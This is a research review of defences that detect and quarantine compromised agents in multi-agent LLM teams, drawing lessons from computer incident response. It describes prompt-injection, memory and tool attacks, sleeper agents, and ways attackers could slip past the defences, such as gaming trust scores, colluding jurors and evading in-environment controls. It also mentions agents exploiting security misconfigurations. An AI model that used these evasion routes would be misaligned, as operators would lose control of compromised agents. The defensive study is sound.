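Zhou and colleagues also tested AgentXposed, a defence that looks for malicious agents by building personality profiles and questioning suspects. It has two modes: one removes a suspect from the team, and the other tries to steer it back to its task. The table shows attack success in random networks after three rounds, with GPT-4o-mini from 2024 and Qwen3-235B from 2025:

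| Attack | Model | No defence | AgentXposed: removal | AgentXposed: steering | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz | GPT-4o-mini | 59.3% | 49.0% | 55.3% | 31.7% | 23.3% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 79.3% | 78.0% | 77.0% | 26.3% | 13.4% |
| Exam questions | GPT-4o-mini | 41.0% | 40.7% | 42.0% | 17.5% | 15.0% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 58.3% | 60.0% | 56.7% | 22.7% | 20.0% |
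| Maths problems | GPT-4o-mini | 18.0% | 35.7% | 26.7% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 10.7% | 7.3% | 3.3% | 3.3% |
| Tool attack | GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 50.3% | 49.0% | 13.1% | 2.1% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 14.3% | 7.7% | 5.0% | 7.3% | 3.7% |
| Memory attack | GPT-4o-mini | 38.3% | 25.3% | 27.0% | 18.0% | 6.1% |
| | Qwen3-235B | 44.0% | 44.0% | 46.0% | 13.3% | 8.7% |

Attack success was lower with removal in four of the ten rows and with steering in six. Most of the differences are small, probably because AgentXposed was poor at finding the attackers. The choice of action hardly matters when detection is poor. On maths problems with GPT-4o-mini, removing suspects was worse than doing nothing. Attack success nearly doubled, and task success fell from 82% to 65%. Steering reduced task success less, to 75%. Removing healthy agents could explain why removal did so badly, but the study doesn't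 report how often that happened.

INFA-Guard did at least as well as G-Safeguard in every row. However, some of its advantage may come from using GPT-4o, which is more capable than GPT-4o-mini, to rewrite the infected agents' replies. GPT-4o's instructions were to give the correct answer as well as remove malicious content, so INFA-Guard may also be fixing ordinary mistakes.

*PropGuard* includes a cleaner comparison, because its researchers kept the same detector and changed only the action. In the full version, the defence repairs the earliest compromised steps of a conversation and reruns everything that depended on them. In the alternative, it simply prunes (cuts out) the compromised parts. The agents used GPT-4o-mini in a random network:

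| Attack | Attack success: repair | Attack success: pruning | Task success: repair | Task success: pruning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General-knowledge quiz | 18.3% | 22.7% | 83.3% | 76.7% |
| Tool attack | 7.3% | 10.3% | 96.7% | 86.7% |
| Memory attack | 7.7% | 11.3% | 93.3% | 85.0% |

Repair did better than pruning on both measures for all three attacks. The task success figures are all multiples of one-sixtieth, which suggests about 60 questions per attack. If so, repair succeeded on 58 questions under tool attacks and pruning on 52. That difference could be partly luck, but the agreement across all three attacks is more convincing. Pruning still prevented most of the harm, since attacks succeeded 45–48% of the time without a defense.

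Repair happens after the three rounds are over, and it works because the agents can have the conversation again. Outside these tests, an operator can't restore a deleted database or reverse a sent payment by rerunning the conversation.

### Following suspicion outward

*PropGuard* examines every agent in every round, so a team of eight agents and three rounds gives it 24 agent states to consider. The search begins with the risk scores described earlier, which use only the agents' replies, and then takes four steps:

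1. The three states with the highest scores become starting points.
2. The inspector, a small language model trained for this task, explores outward from each one. It can read messages, memory and tool results, and it decides which neighbour to add next and when to stop.
3. Another model judges whether each collected state is really harmful.
4. The defence traces the harmful states back to their sources, repairs those and reruns what followed.

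The inspector is told that it is "worse to miss a compromised node than to include a benign one". This rule makes sense here because including an agent only leads to another check. It would do more harm if every included agent went straight into quarantine, because benign agents would be quarantined too.

One memory attack shows why the steps after scoring matter. By the last round, the two highest-scoring agents, at 0.998 and 0.994, were healthy and still giving the correct answer. The third was infected. The three attackers scored only 0.82 to 0.84, so isolating the top three agents would have removed two that were right and left every attacker in place. Starting from those top three, the inspector collected 20 of the 24 states, and the next model cleared four of them. The defence finally identified all three attackers, plus one agent that had been healthy at the start. It repaired all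 four, and the team then agreed on the correct answer.

In this example, the inspector also collected most of the team's activity, which shows how broad the search can become. In a second example, where the first scores were accurate, it collected only four states and identified the three attackers with no false alarms.

Averaged over many cases, the trained inspector's exploration worked better than relying on scores. Under tool attacks, attack success was 7.3% with the trained inspector, 18.7% when the search always moved to the highest-scoring neighbour, 24.0% when it took the highest-scoring states from the whole graph, and 27.3% when it explored every neighbour in turn. Without access to memory and tool results, attack success rose from 7.3% to 23.0% for tool attacks and from 7.7% to 25.7% for memory attacks.

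### Isolating at once or waiting for more evidence

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DynaTrust*, studied sleeper agents, which behave normally until a trigger makes them act maliciously. Their defence checks every instruction that one agent sends to another. A small language model lets through the clearly harmless ones. A jury of other agents with relevant expertise votes on the rest, and each vote counts for more if the juror is confident and has a good record.

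The defence also keeps a trust score for every agent:

trust = α / (α + β)

Here α grows with each instruction judged safe, and β grows with each one judged unsafe. An unsafe instruction counts for much more than a safe one. When an agent's trust falls below 0.3, the defence isolates it and starts a replacement with the same role and links but none of its memory. This resembles the standby arrangement described earlier, except that the replacement doesn't exist until it is needed.

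Li and colleagues compared this with isolating an agent after its first failed check. They used coding tasks, four popular frameworks for agent teams and five models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which date from 2025 or earlier. The averages were:

| Policy | Attacks stopped | Ordinary tasks completed | Ordinary tasks wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0% | 85.4% | Not applicable |
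| Isolate after one failed check | 94.8% | 66.5% | 15.3% |
| Isolate when trust is low | 92.4% | 84.9% | 2.2% |

These figures exclude attacks that the models refused. Immediate isolation stopped slightly more attacks, but the team completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Task success fell by 19 percentage points. Even if every wrongly flagged task had failed, that would explain only about 13 of those points, so isolation probably damaged other tasks too, perhaps because the isolated agents could no longer help.

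Waiting to isolate an agent is also risky. In one run of 100 turns, trust in a sleeper agent dropped after an attack at turn 7, but the defence didn't isolate it until turn 69. The check on each instruction can block individual attacks in the meantime. But if the check misses an irreversible action, a gradual loss of trust comes too late to prevent the harm.

A patient attacker could also exploit the trust formula. Suppose an unsafe instruction counts ten times as much as a safe one. It then takes five unsafe instructions to bring trust below 0.3 after 20 safe ones, and 47 after 200 safe ones. An operator could reduce this problem by giving less weight to old behaviour. The jury is another weak point, because Li and colleagues assume that most jurors are honest, and a group of compromised agents with the same expertise could protect one another.

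### Stopping messages before delivery

*SAIGuard* tries to stop an attack before any agent reads it. A graph neural network uses an incoming message and the state of its intended recipient to estimate how the message would affect the team over the next rounds. This approximation takes less computation than running the agents themselves. A second component, trained only on normal conversations, tries to reconstruct the predicted states. It tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar patterns, so a large error for any agent or for the whole team raises an alarm.

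The alarm threshold is the median error in normal conversations plus three times a measure of the errors' spread that a few extreme values can't easily distort. Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but blocks more harmless messages.

When an alarm goes off, the defence stops the message and leaves the agent running. It blocks a malicious message that comes from outside the team. If someone has tampered with a message between two healthy agents, it discards that message and asks the sender to write a new one.

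With GPT-4o-mini, and averaged over the four types of network, the results were:

| Attack | Attack success: no defence | Attack success: G-Safeguard | Attack success: *SAIGuard* | Task success: G-Safeguard | Task success: *SAIGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 19.3% | 9.4% | 8.5% | 87.3% | 88.0% |
| Tool attack | 54.1% | 18.1% | 9.6% | 66.9% | 88.2% |
| Memory attack | 51.2% | 39.7% | 3.4% | 77.8% | 94.3% |
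| Tampering with messages | 14.0% | 2.3% | 0% | 86.1% | 89.0% |

The gap in task success is a good reason to block messages where possible, especially for an agent that many others depend on. But it doesn't show that blocking beats isolation in general, because the two defences use different detectors. For attacks on individual agents, *SAIGuard* also replaces the malicious prompts it detects with harmless ones. An agent that would have attacked the others then helps with the task, whereas under G-Safeguard the team loses its help. An operator can recover an agent this way only if the compromise is in a message that the agent hasn't yet read. If it is already in the agent's memory, or the attacker has the agent's credentials, blocking the next message won't remove the compromise.

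### The effect on cooperation

Peigné and colleagues ran the clearest study of how security affects cooperation, though it didn't involve quarantine. They gave all seven agents in a simulated chemistry laboratory the same protection, without trying to find out which were compromised. After the team had started its normal work, they sent a malicious instruction to one of five agents. They excluded two agents as recipients, the manager because of its authority and the robot engineer because it would probably carry out the instruction itself without spreading it.

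The warning and the false memory described earlier each came in a passive form, which encouraged the agent to refuse, and an active form, which also encouraged it to stop the attack from spreading. With five OpenAI models from 2024, 12 malicious instructions and three runs of each, there were 180 runs per defence:

| Defence | Runs without an explosion |
|---|---|
| None | 76.7% |
| Passive memory | 83.3% |
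| Passive warning | 87.2% |
| Active warning | 87.8% |
| Active memory | 90.0% |

The active memory prevented an explosion in only four more runs than the active warning, too few to rank them. The results also varied by model. GPT-4o-mini avoided an explosion in 50% of runs with no defence, 50% with the passive memory and 86% with the active memory.

To measure cooperation, Peigné and colleagues gave six strange but harmless requests to each of 30 agents with realistic message histories. A warning greatly reduced how many requests the agents accepted, while the active memory did not.

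The newer defences may avoid much of the trade-off between security and cooperation on routine work. DynaTrust provides the best evidence, because its ordinary tasks had an objective test of whether the code worked, and a team using it completed almost as many as an undefended team. The improvements in task success from INFA-Guard, PropGuard and SAIGuard were measured in teams under attack, where any effective defence should help, so they don't show how much work the defence would disrupt when there is no attack. None of the four appears to have repeated the test with strange but harmless requests, which a detector of unusual behaviour is most likely to flag.

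### The same defence scores differently in different papers

Three of the papers tested G-Safeguard against tool attacks with GPT-4o-mini agents in a random network, and got very different results:

| Paper | No defence | G-Safeguard | INFA-Guard | *PropGuard* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26.2% | 3.3% | – | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | 67.5% | 13.1% | 2.1% | – |
| *PropGuard* | 48.3% | 25.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |

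Each new defence beat the older ones in the paper that introduced it, and the older ones did worse there than their developers had reported. This can happen without dishonesty. Attack success rates without a defence also differ a lot between papers, so the attacks or the agents' instructions probably differed too, and researchers usually know best how to set up their own system. An operator therefore shouldn't compare figures from different papers or expect a published attack success rate to hold in a new system.

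### Few attackers, many agents

How useful these detectors would be in practice depends most on the share of attackers. Three attackers among eight agents is a prevalence of 37.5%. DynaTrust's test had one attack for every five ordinary tasks. Its false positive rate was 2.2%, so if we treat the share of attacks it stopped as its detection rate, about 89% of its flags in that test would be correct.

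Suppose 10,000 agents each do one task per day, and ten of those tasks involve an attack. The same rates would give about nine correct flags and 220 false ones, so only 4% of the flags would be correct. Under the policy of isolating after one failed check, the operator would catch nine or ten attacks and isolate more than 1,500 healthy agents every day.

The share of *SAIGuard*'s flags that are correct also depends on how common malicious messages are. In a memory-attack test, 98.4% of the messages it flagged were malicious, and it caught 99.0% of the malicious ones. If three of every eight messages in that test were malicious, its false positive rate was about 1%. At these rates, only about 9% of its flags would be correct in a system where one message in 1,000 is malicious.

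These defences could still be useful in a large fleet if the response to a flag causes little disruption. Blocking 220 instructions a day and asking the senders to rephrase them may be acceptable, while isolating 220 agents probably isn't. The 2.2% figure comes from short coding exercises, so it could be too low or too high for another fleet.

Most of the studies don't provide enough information for this calculation. Of the five defences, only DynaTrust has a published false positive rate, and that rate counts tasks instead of agents. *PropGuard* reports how well its defence identifies attack sources, but only for teams that contain at least one.

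### Simple attackers and old models

The attackers in these tests are also easier to deal with than a capable human would be. In the standard test, they follow fixed instructions. On maths problems, for example, Wang and colleagues told them to contradict the other agents even when those agents were right. DynaTrust's sleeper agents hide for a while, but they don't know the trust threshold or try to stay above it. None of the studies seems to have tested an attacker who knows how the defence works and adapts to it. Several detectors also learned from simulated attacks of the same kinds they later faced. *SAIGuard* avoids this by learning only from normal conversations, but an attacker could still try to make a malicious message look normal.

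Nearly all the results come from models released in 2024 and 2025, most commonly GPT-4o-mini, and newer models could change them in either direction. Newer models might resist these attacks better, which would leave fewer successful attacks for the defence to prevent. In 2025, GPT-4o agents in a random network already followed the malicious tool instruction only 3% of the time without a defence and 4% with G-Safeguard. But newer models may also write more persuasive attacks.

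The larger tests, with 20 to 80 agents, show that some detectors can handle more agents than they were trained on, but these tests involve only a few rounds of conversation. None of the tests covers a fleet where agents work for weeks, share files and hold real credentials, so they can't show whether a carrier would infect agents again after a quarantine ends.

An operator can fill part of this gap by replaying legitimate work through the defence and noting which jobs its false alarms would have interrupted. The replay should include unusual work, such as a product launch or a month-end report, because that is when false alarms are most likely and losing an agent is most disruptive. A security team can then attack one or two test agents in a group of several hundred, using at least one attack designed to avoid the detector.

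## What incident response for compromised computers teaches

Security teams have isolated suspect computers for decades, usually with unreliable detectors and while users wanted their machines back. The teams' routines cover matters that most experiments with language-model agents leave out, such as preserving evidence, dealing with stolen passwords and deciding when a machine can return to use. Many of these routines also suit AI agents, but some depend on features of computers that agents don't share.

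### How responders contain a suspect computer

Responders begin with triage, checking whether an alert is real and how urgent it is. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gave influential advice on this in its *Computer Security Incident Handling Guide* (SP 800-61). Revision 2, from 2012, recommended ranking incidents by their effect on services, their effect on information and the effort needed to recover, rather than handling them in order of arrival.

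Responders then save evidence, starting with whatever will disappear first. *Guidelines for Evidence Collection and Archiving* (Brezinski and Killalea, 2002) gives the usual order as memory and the list of running processes, then temporary files, then the disk. It advises against shutting the machine down before this is finished, and against trusting the machine's own programs, which an intruder may have altered.

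Unplugging the network cable isolates a computer, but it also locks out remote responders. Security software can instead block every connection except its own. A computer isolated through Microsoft Defender for Endpoint loses contact with other machines but stays connected to the Defender service, so responders can keep monitoring it and can release it later.

Isolating the computer doesn't stop an intruder from using a stolen password somewhere else, so responders also disable accounts and replace credentials. Replacing a credential once may not be enough. On many Windows networks, an account called krbtgt holds the key that protects login tickets, and an intruder who steals this key can forge a ticket for any user. The network accepts the previous key as well as the current one, so administrators have to change the key twice.

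Finally, responders remove the cause and return the machine to use. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-61* summarises the steps: delete the malware, fix the weakness that let it in, restore or rebuild from a clean backup, change passwords and tighten the firewall rules. Responders then confirm that the machine works normally and may watch it more closely for a while in case they missed something.

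### What NIST told responders to weigh

In Revision 2, NIST listed six criteria for choosing how to contain an incident. Most of them correspond to a term in the cost rule for a single agent:

| Criterion in Revision 2 | Place in the cost rule |
|---|---|
| Possible damage and theft | The harm *H* |
| Need to preserve evidence | A separate benefit of isolation |
| Availability of services | The cost *c* |
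| Time and resources the measure needs | The cost *c*, plus harm done before the measure takes effect |
| Effectiveness, such as partial or full containment | The share of harm averted, *e* |
| How long the measure will last | The cost *c*, which grows with time |

The criteria did not include the probability of compromise. Revision 2 put containment after detection and analysis, so the criteria were for incidents that responders had largely confirmed. This works when a team has a few suspect computers and can examine each one. But an operator with 175 flagged agents, of which only 10 are compromised, has to choose a first response before anyone can confirm most of the cases.

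NIST replaced the guide in 2025 with Revision 3, which is organised around the six functions of its Cybersecurity Framework: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. The first three prepare an organisation for incidents, and lessons from any function can lead to changes in the others. NIST left most detailed procedures to other resources because techniques change too quickly for a fixed document. The framework's examples of containment include automatic action by security software, manual action by responders and moving a computer to a separate network for repair.

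### Isolating at once or watching first

Responders disagree about whether to isolate the first compromised computer they find. An intruder who has broken into ten computers may notice when one goes offline. In *Technical Approaches to Uncovering and Remediating Malicious Activity* (2020), cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States warned against acting too early. Blocking the intruder's servers or resetting a few passwords may reveal the investigation, and the intruder may then switch to access that nobody has found. The agencies advised responders to understand the extent of the intrusion first and to discuss it over a separate network that the intruder can't read.

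In Revision 2, NIST called delayed containment dangerous because the intruder could gain more access or attack other systems. It also warned that an organisation could be legally liable if it knowingly left a compromised machine running and the intruder used it to attack somebody else.

Whether to isolate compromised computers immediately or watch the intruder first depends on how many more computers watching would reveal and how much harm the intruder could do in the meantime. In a rough example, an intruder controls ten computers, each causing 1 unit of harm a day, and responders have found four. If they isolate those four now, the intruder hides better and keeps the other six for another ten days, causing 60 units of harm. If they watch for two days, they find nine and isolate them together. The ten computers cause 20 units of harm during those two days, and the one they missed causes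 10 more over the next ten days, for a total of 30. Watching therefore prevents 30 units of harm. But if the intruder could also cause a single loss of 1,000 units, for example by encrypting the company's files, watching is the worse choice once it raises the chance of that loss by more than 3 percentage points.

Watching makes most sense against a patient human intruder who is stealing information slowly and has several hidden ways in. Immediate isolation is better against ransomware, self-spreading software and anyone who can do irreversible damage. It is also better when responders already know the full extent of the intrusion, since they would learn little by waiting.

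For agents, isolating at once is usually better than watching first. Agents can act quickly, and discovering a self-copying instruction doesn't cause it to change how it works. If the logs are complete, the operator can also work out what an agent read and whom it wrote to without leaving it running. The case for watching is stronger when a human attacker is directing the agents or when the agents communicate through channels that nobody logs. For example, OpenAI's agents had another message board running soon after the company wiped the first.

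An operator can isolate a suspect agent and still study the attack. Revision 2 mentions redirecting an intruder to a sandbox, a closed environment where responders can observe the attack safely. This is hard to do convincingly with a human intruder, but an operator can freeze an agent, copy its state and run the copy with simulated tools and fake credentials. The copy's actions may show what the attacker wanted. However, the copy may behave differently if the simulation is unconvincing, so good behaviour in the sandbox isn't enough to clear the original.

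### Letting software isolate machines

Automated containment removes the delay of waiting for a person. Microsoft's automatic attack disruption combines signals about an incident from computers, user accounts, email and cloud applications. When they indicate with high confidence that an attack is under way, the software can disable a user account or make other computers block communication with a compromised one. Administrators can exclude chosen accounts from automatic action, and responders can undo mistaken actions.

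Operators need to combine different signals because high confidence takes a lot of evidence. In the fleet of 1,000 agents with 10 compromised, an operator who wants to be 99% sure before isolating an agent needs a likelihood ratio of 99 × 99, or about 9,800. If each flag from a detector has a likelihood ratio of 6, the operator would need six independent flags from it on the same agent.

Requiring high confidence before isolating an agent reduces false quarantines but leaves many probably compromised agents running. In the earlier four-action example, isolation was the best choice when the probability of compromise was above 80%. At 90%, isolating the agent has an expected loss of 24.5, compared with 90 for leaving it running. An operator who reserves automatic isolation for near-certain cases should therefore let the software apply rate limits at much lower probabilities.

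The undo path and the exclusions are worth copying, with some care. An attacker who takes over an excluded account escapes automatic containment, and the accounts that administrators most want to exclude tend to be those that would do the most damage. Microsoft has dealt with part of this problem for domain controllers, the servers that manage logins on a Windows network. By its own 2025 figures, attackers breached a domain controller in more than 78% of human-operated attacks, and in more than 35% a domain controller was the main machine spreading ransomware. Isolating one completely could stop everybody from logging in, so the software blocks only selected kinds of traffic. An operator could treat a planner the same way, blocking its file transfers and new contacts while letting it assign routine work.

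### A false quarantine at scale

On 21 April 2010, the antivirus company McAfee sent its customers a faulty update. The updated software wrongly identified svchost.exe, which runs many of Windows' basic services, as a virus. On computers with Windows XP Service Pack 3, it quarantined or deleted the file. Many of these computers lost their network connection and restarted repeatedly.

The Associated Press reported that about a third of hospitals in Rhode Island postponed elective surgery and stopped treating emergency patients without serious injuries. At the University of Michigan's medical school, 8,000 of 25,000 computers crashed. McAfee withdrew the update within hours and estimated that the fault had affected fewer than 0.5% of its corporate customers. But computers without a network connection couldn't download the fix, so staff had to repair many of them by hand. McAfee later explained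 that it hadn't tested the update on this version of Windows with the affected version of its own software.

An average false positive rate doesn't capture this kind of failure. In a fleet of 1,000 agents, a detector that wrongly flags an average of 1% per day might flag ten different agents every day, or none for 99 days and all 1,000 on the hundredth. In the second case, the operator loses every agent and its backup at once. Agents are especially exposed to this because many share a model, instructions and a file format. If a new version of a detector wrongly flags a sentence in the standard instructions, it will flag every agent that has them.

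Operators can reduce the danger by releasing each new detector rule to a few agents first. If the rule would wrongly flag a tenth of healthy agents, a trial on 20 of them has an 88% chance of exposing the problem. The trial has to include every common type of agent because a faulty rule may affect only some types, just as McAfee's update was harmless on most computers. The cap on automatic isolations described earlier would also limit the damage.

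Restoring an agent must not depend on anything that quarantine can disable. An operator should be able to do it from a separate administrator account, without help from the agent or its planner. The industry still hadn't fully solved this problem 14 years later, in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers by Microsoft's estimate. Many again needed repair by hand.

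### AWS's sequence for agents

The cloud provider AWS has published one of the more specific procedures for containing agents. When an anomaly passes a severity threshold, software takes three steps in order:

1. It saves a snapshot of the agent's memory, active sessions and pending operations.
2. It attaches a rule to the agent's role that denies every request. The role itself remains, so investigators can still examine it.
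3. It announces the quarantine to dependent workflows, which switch to their fallback paths.

AWS expects isolation within minutes and warns against leaving an agent running for hours while a person decides. It also warns against stopping the agent's process without revoking its credentials, because the agent could then restart with the same identity and permissions. The software that manages agents often restarts any that stop unexpectedly.

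Taking the snapshot first follows the practice, used for compromised computers, of saving volatile evidence before it disappears. But an agent that is still running could finish a harmful action during the snapshot. If the software allows it, the operator should pause the agent first, then take the snapshot and revoke the credentials. If the operator can't pause an agent that can do something irreversible, revoking its credentials first seems safer, even if some evidence is lost.

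In the third step, the agencies' 2020 advice to keep an investigation off the compromised network applies to agents too. If other agents can read the quarantine notice, any that are compromised will learn of it. The notice should go only to the software that routes work between agents.

Restoring an agent is deliberately harder than isolating it. AWS recommends requiring several people to authorise restoration, so that one hasty or deceived responder can't return a compromised agent to work too soon. However, this increases the staff time needed to reverse false quarantines. If two approvers each read the evidence, clearing the 165 healthy agents flagged in the earlier fleet would take 55 to 110 hours of staff time instead of 28 to 55. An operator could require two approvers only for agents with dangerous permissions and let one person release the rest.

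Robert Saul, who manages AWS's customer incident response team, stresses preparing before any alarm by listing every identity an AI system uses, including keys, service accounts and the tokens that let one service act for another (Saul, 2026). He also recommends drawing up a decision tree covering what the team can isolate without breaking the service and what harm doing nothing would cause. These two questions correspond to *c* and *H*, so the tree already contains most of the cost rule.

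### What the US government recommends

Officials are extending computer incident response to AI rather than starting again. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, describe a federal aim to add AI incidents to existing doctrine. The response framework from the Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry group, includes a section on aligning with Revision 3 of NIST's SP 800-61. But according to a conference abstract published by NIST (2026), each phase of the traditional process needs rethinking when the target is an autonomous agent. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), which followed a May workshop with more than 400 participants, lists updating SP 800-61 as future work.

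NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published the most detailed government advice so far, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, in October 2026. Its ten voluntary practices are for organisations that train or test highly capable agents, and some also apply to organisations that use such agents. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the US government's current term for AI.

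The practices concern "control incidents", in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break the operator's limits. A footnote excludes actions that result from adversarial prompt injection or from a backdoor deliberately put in the model, because the agent was then following instructions, even though they came from an attacker. The NSA (2026) press release describes control incidents more loosely, as significant actions outside the user's intent, which could easily include those caused by prompt injection.

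The exclusion splits compromised agents between two kinds of incident. An agent that follows its own unauthorised strategy can cause a control incident. One that obeys an injected email usually falls under the older definition of a cybersecurity incident, which covers threats to information systems and violations of security policy. Agents converted by other agents are harder to classify, because the definition doesn't specify whether another agent counts as an "adversarial source". The categories are useful for reporting and for finding the cause, but the first response shouldn't depend on them. When an alarm shows an agent copying customer records to an unknown server, the operator may not know for hours whether the agent is following its own strategy or someone else's instructions, so the same isolation procedure should work in both cases.

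Several of the recommendations make later quarantine easier. NIST, NSA and CISA advise operators to:

- give agents only the access they need
- run them on infrastructure that is used once and then discarded
- limit communication between them to intended channels
- send any necessary network traffic through a monitored gateway
- write a policy that links particular scenarios to responses, with software to enforce it
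- build ways to block, contain or terminate agents quickly

They also warn operators to expect agents to often find and exploit mistakes in security settings. This affects the management channel, because malware sometimes disables the security software on a computer, and a capable agent may likewise get around a control that runs inside its own environment. The switch that isolates an agent should therefore be at the gateway or in the service that runs the model, where the agent can't change it.

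The later practices follow the usual order for responding to a compromised computer: collect and analyse evidence, shut down the unwanted activity, then verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want companies to have shut-down policies and want executives, once they learn of the risks, to help decide whether to pause or restart a project. Executives should be involved in deciding whether to restart a whole evaluation, but involving them would be far too slow for isolating one agent, so the policy should list the actions staff and software can take without asking.

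The agencies also caution against relying only on AI systems to monitor and restrain other AI systems. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that frontier companies rely almost entirely on AI for this because there is too much data for people to read. The practical compromise for most operators is probably to have AI systems read everything, have people check a random sample, and set fixed technical limits that don't depend on the AI systems' judgement.

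CISA's alert *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) addresses speed more directly. It concerns attackers' own agents, which criminals and others use to break into networks. CISA had responded to many such incidents at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. The attackers used familiar methods, but the agents let them work faster and against more targets.

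CISA's main recommendation for containment is to name the people who may carry out actions that the organisation has approved and tested in advance. It also recommends that teams practise collecting disk images, files and memory quickly. Both recommendations apply equally to an operator's own AI agents. If responders have to find out during an incident who may stop an agent, they lose much of the benefit of early detection.

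### OpenAI's halt system

OpenAI described a faster control in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, compared with the minutes that AWS allows. It acts on the model instead of asking an agent to stop.

The 35 seconds are counted from the order to halt, however, and deciding to give that order can take much longer. OpenAI's deadline for ruling out a severe alert is 30 minutes, more than 50 times as long as the halt. Recognising a real alert five minutes sooner would therefore help much more than halting ten seconds faster, except where software gives the order. Even with software giving the order, 35 seconds would have been too slow in the smart-home test, where the first bad command was due 7.6 seconds after the alert. Actions like that need a delay or an approval step built in beforehand.

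Stopping a model's output also may not stop what its agents have already started. A script can keep copying files after the agent that wrote it has stopped, and a stolen key still works. A halt is therefore best followed by capturing evidence and revoking access. If one job contains hundreds of agents, a halt also stops the ones that aren't compromised.

### Which practices carry over

The table compares a suspect computer with a suspect agent and gives a judgement on the corresponding host practice:

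| | Suspect computer | Suspect agent | Host practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity and restart | Usually one machine with its own name | A session that can restart in seconds and may share a role | Needs changing: block the identity as well as the process |
| Volatile evidence | Memory that disappears at shutdown | Context, pending tool calls and temporary files | Transfers |
| Clean image | Software that responders can compare with a known copy | Software plus memory that changes during normal work | Needs changing: check memory separately |
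| Shared weaknesses | A patch can close the hole | The same model may fall for the same text again | Fails if the operator only rebuilds |
| Valid credentials | Odd logins may reveal an intruder | Attacks can use the agent's normal access | Revocation transfers, but detection often fails |
| Speed | Minutes to months | Seconds to weeks | Needs changing: authorise actions in advance |
| Dependants | Users and other services | Also other agents, which may act on its unfinished work | Needs changing: check the work it has handed over |

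Evidence is in one respect easier to collect from agents than from other software, because much of the information an agent uses is text that an operator with good logs can copy exactly and read. But running the agent again may not reproduce what it did, because a language model can respond differently to the same input. The snapshot therefore needs to include the model version, settings and tool results as well as the conversation. Microsoft recommends keeping evidence in storage that nobody can alter, which is particularly useful when the suspected agent has permission to edit files.

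Evidence can also be dangerous to examine, so malware analysts open suspicious files on separate machines. An AI system that reads a compromised agent's transcript needs similar protection, because the transcript still contains the instructions that compromised the agent. That system should have only the tools to read the transcript and write a report, and no access to the agents' shared memory.

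A clean image is harder to define for an agent than for an ordinary computer. Responders can check a program file by calculating a short fingerprint of it and comparing that with the original's. The same check can be automated for an agent's code and startup instructions, but it doesn't work for memory, because a useful fact and a planted lie both change the fingerprint. Operators have to judge new memory entries by their source and content, or restore an older copy of the memory.

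Rebuilding a compromised agent doesn't fully fix the problem when the weakness is in the model. After a worm infects a computer through a software flaw, staff can patch the flaw before reconnecting the computer. A rebuilt agent has the same weights as the old one, and the operator often can't change them. The closest substitutes for a patch are a filter, a warning in the instructions, narrower permissions or a different model. If the attack worked on one agent, the operator should assume it can work on every agent with the same model and similar instructions, and should apply the chosen protection across the fleet before resetting any agent.

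Revoking credentials works as well for agents as for people, provided that agents don't share them, but login records are less useful for detecting a compromised agent. A login from an unfamiliar country or at an odd hour may reveal a stolen password, whereas an agent compromised by prompt injection logs in from the usual place with its own key and uses its usual tools. AWS recommends services that check for unexpected regions, unusual combinations of services and known malicious addresses. These will catch some attacks, but they are unlikely to detect a support agent that sends the wrong customer's file in an ordinary email.

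The agents that depend on a quarantined agent need more attention than the machines that depend on a failed computer. Machines report errors when their file server goes down, but agents may continue from the quarantined agent's last message and carry out any harmful step it left ready to run. The quarantine should therefore hold the agent's recent handoffs as well as its future messages.

### Numbers the guidance leaves out

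None of this guidance appears to give a probability of compromise at which an operator should isolate an agent. AWS tells operators to define severity thresholds but doesn't suggest values. NIST, NSA and CISA advise organisations to set their own indicators, criteria and severity scores, and list severity scores as an area for future work. Most of the published numbers are times, such as OpenAI's 35 seconds and 30 minutes.

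No single threshold would suit every agent, as the earlier examples showed. But an instruction to act on "severe" anomalies leaves whoever is on duty to decide what counts as severe, which is the hardest part of the decision.

An operator can instead put numbers into Saul's decision tree. The hub in the earlier example could cause a total harm of 400, so the operator would leave it running if the probability of compromise were below 2.5%, rate-limit it between 2.5% and 39%, and isolate it above 39%. AWS recommends testing containment every quarter, and these tests can also show how long isolating the hub takes and whether it is as disruptive as the operator assumed.
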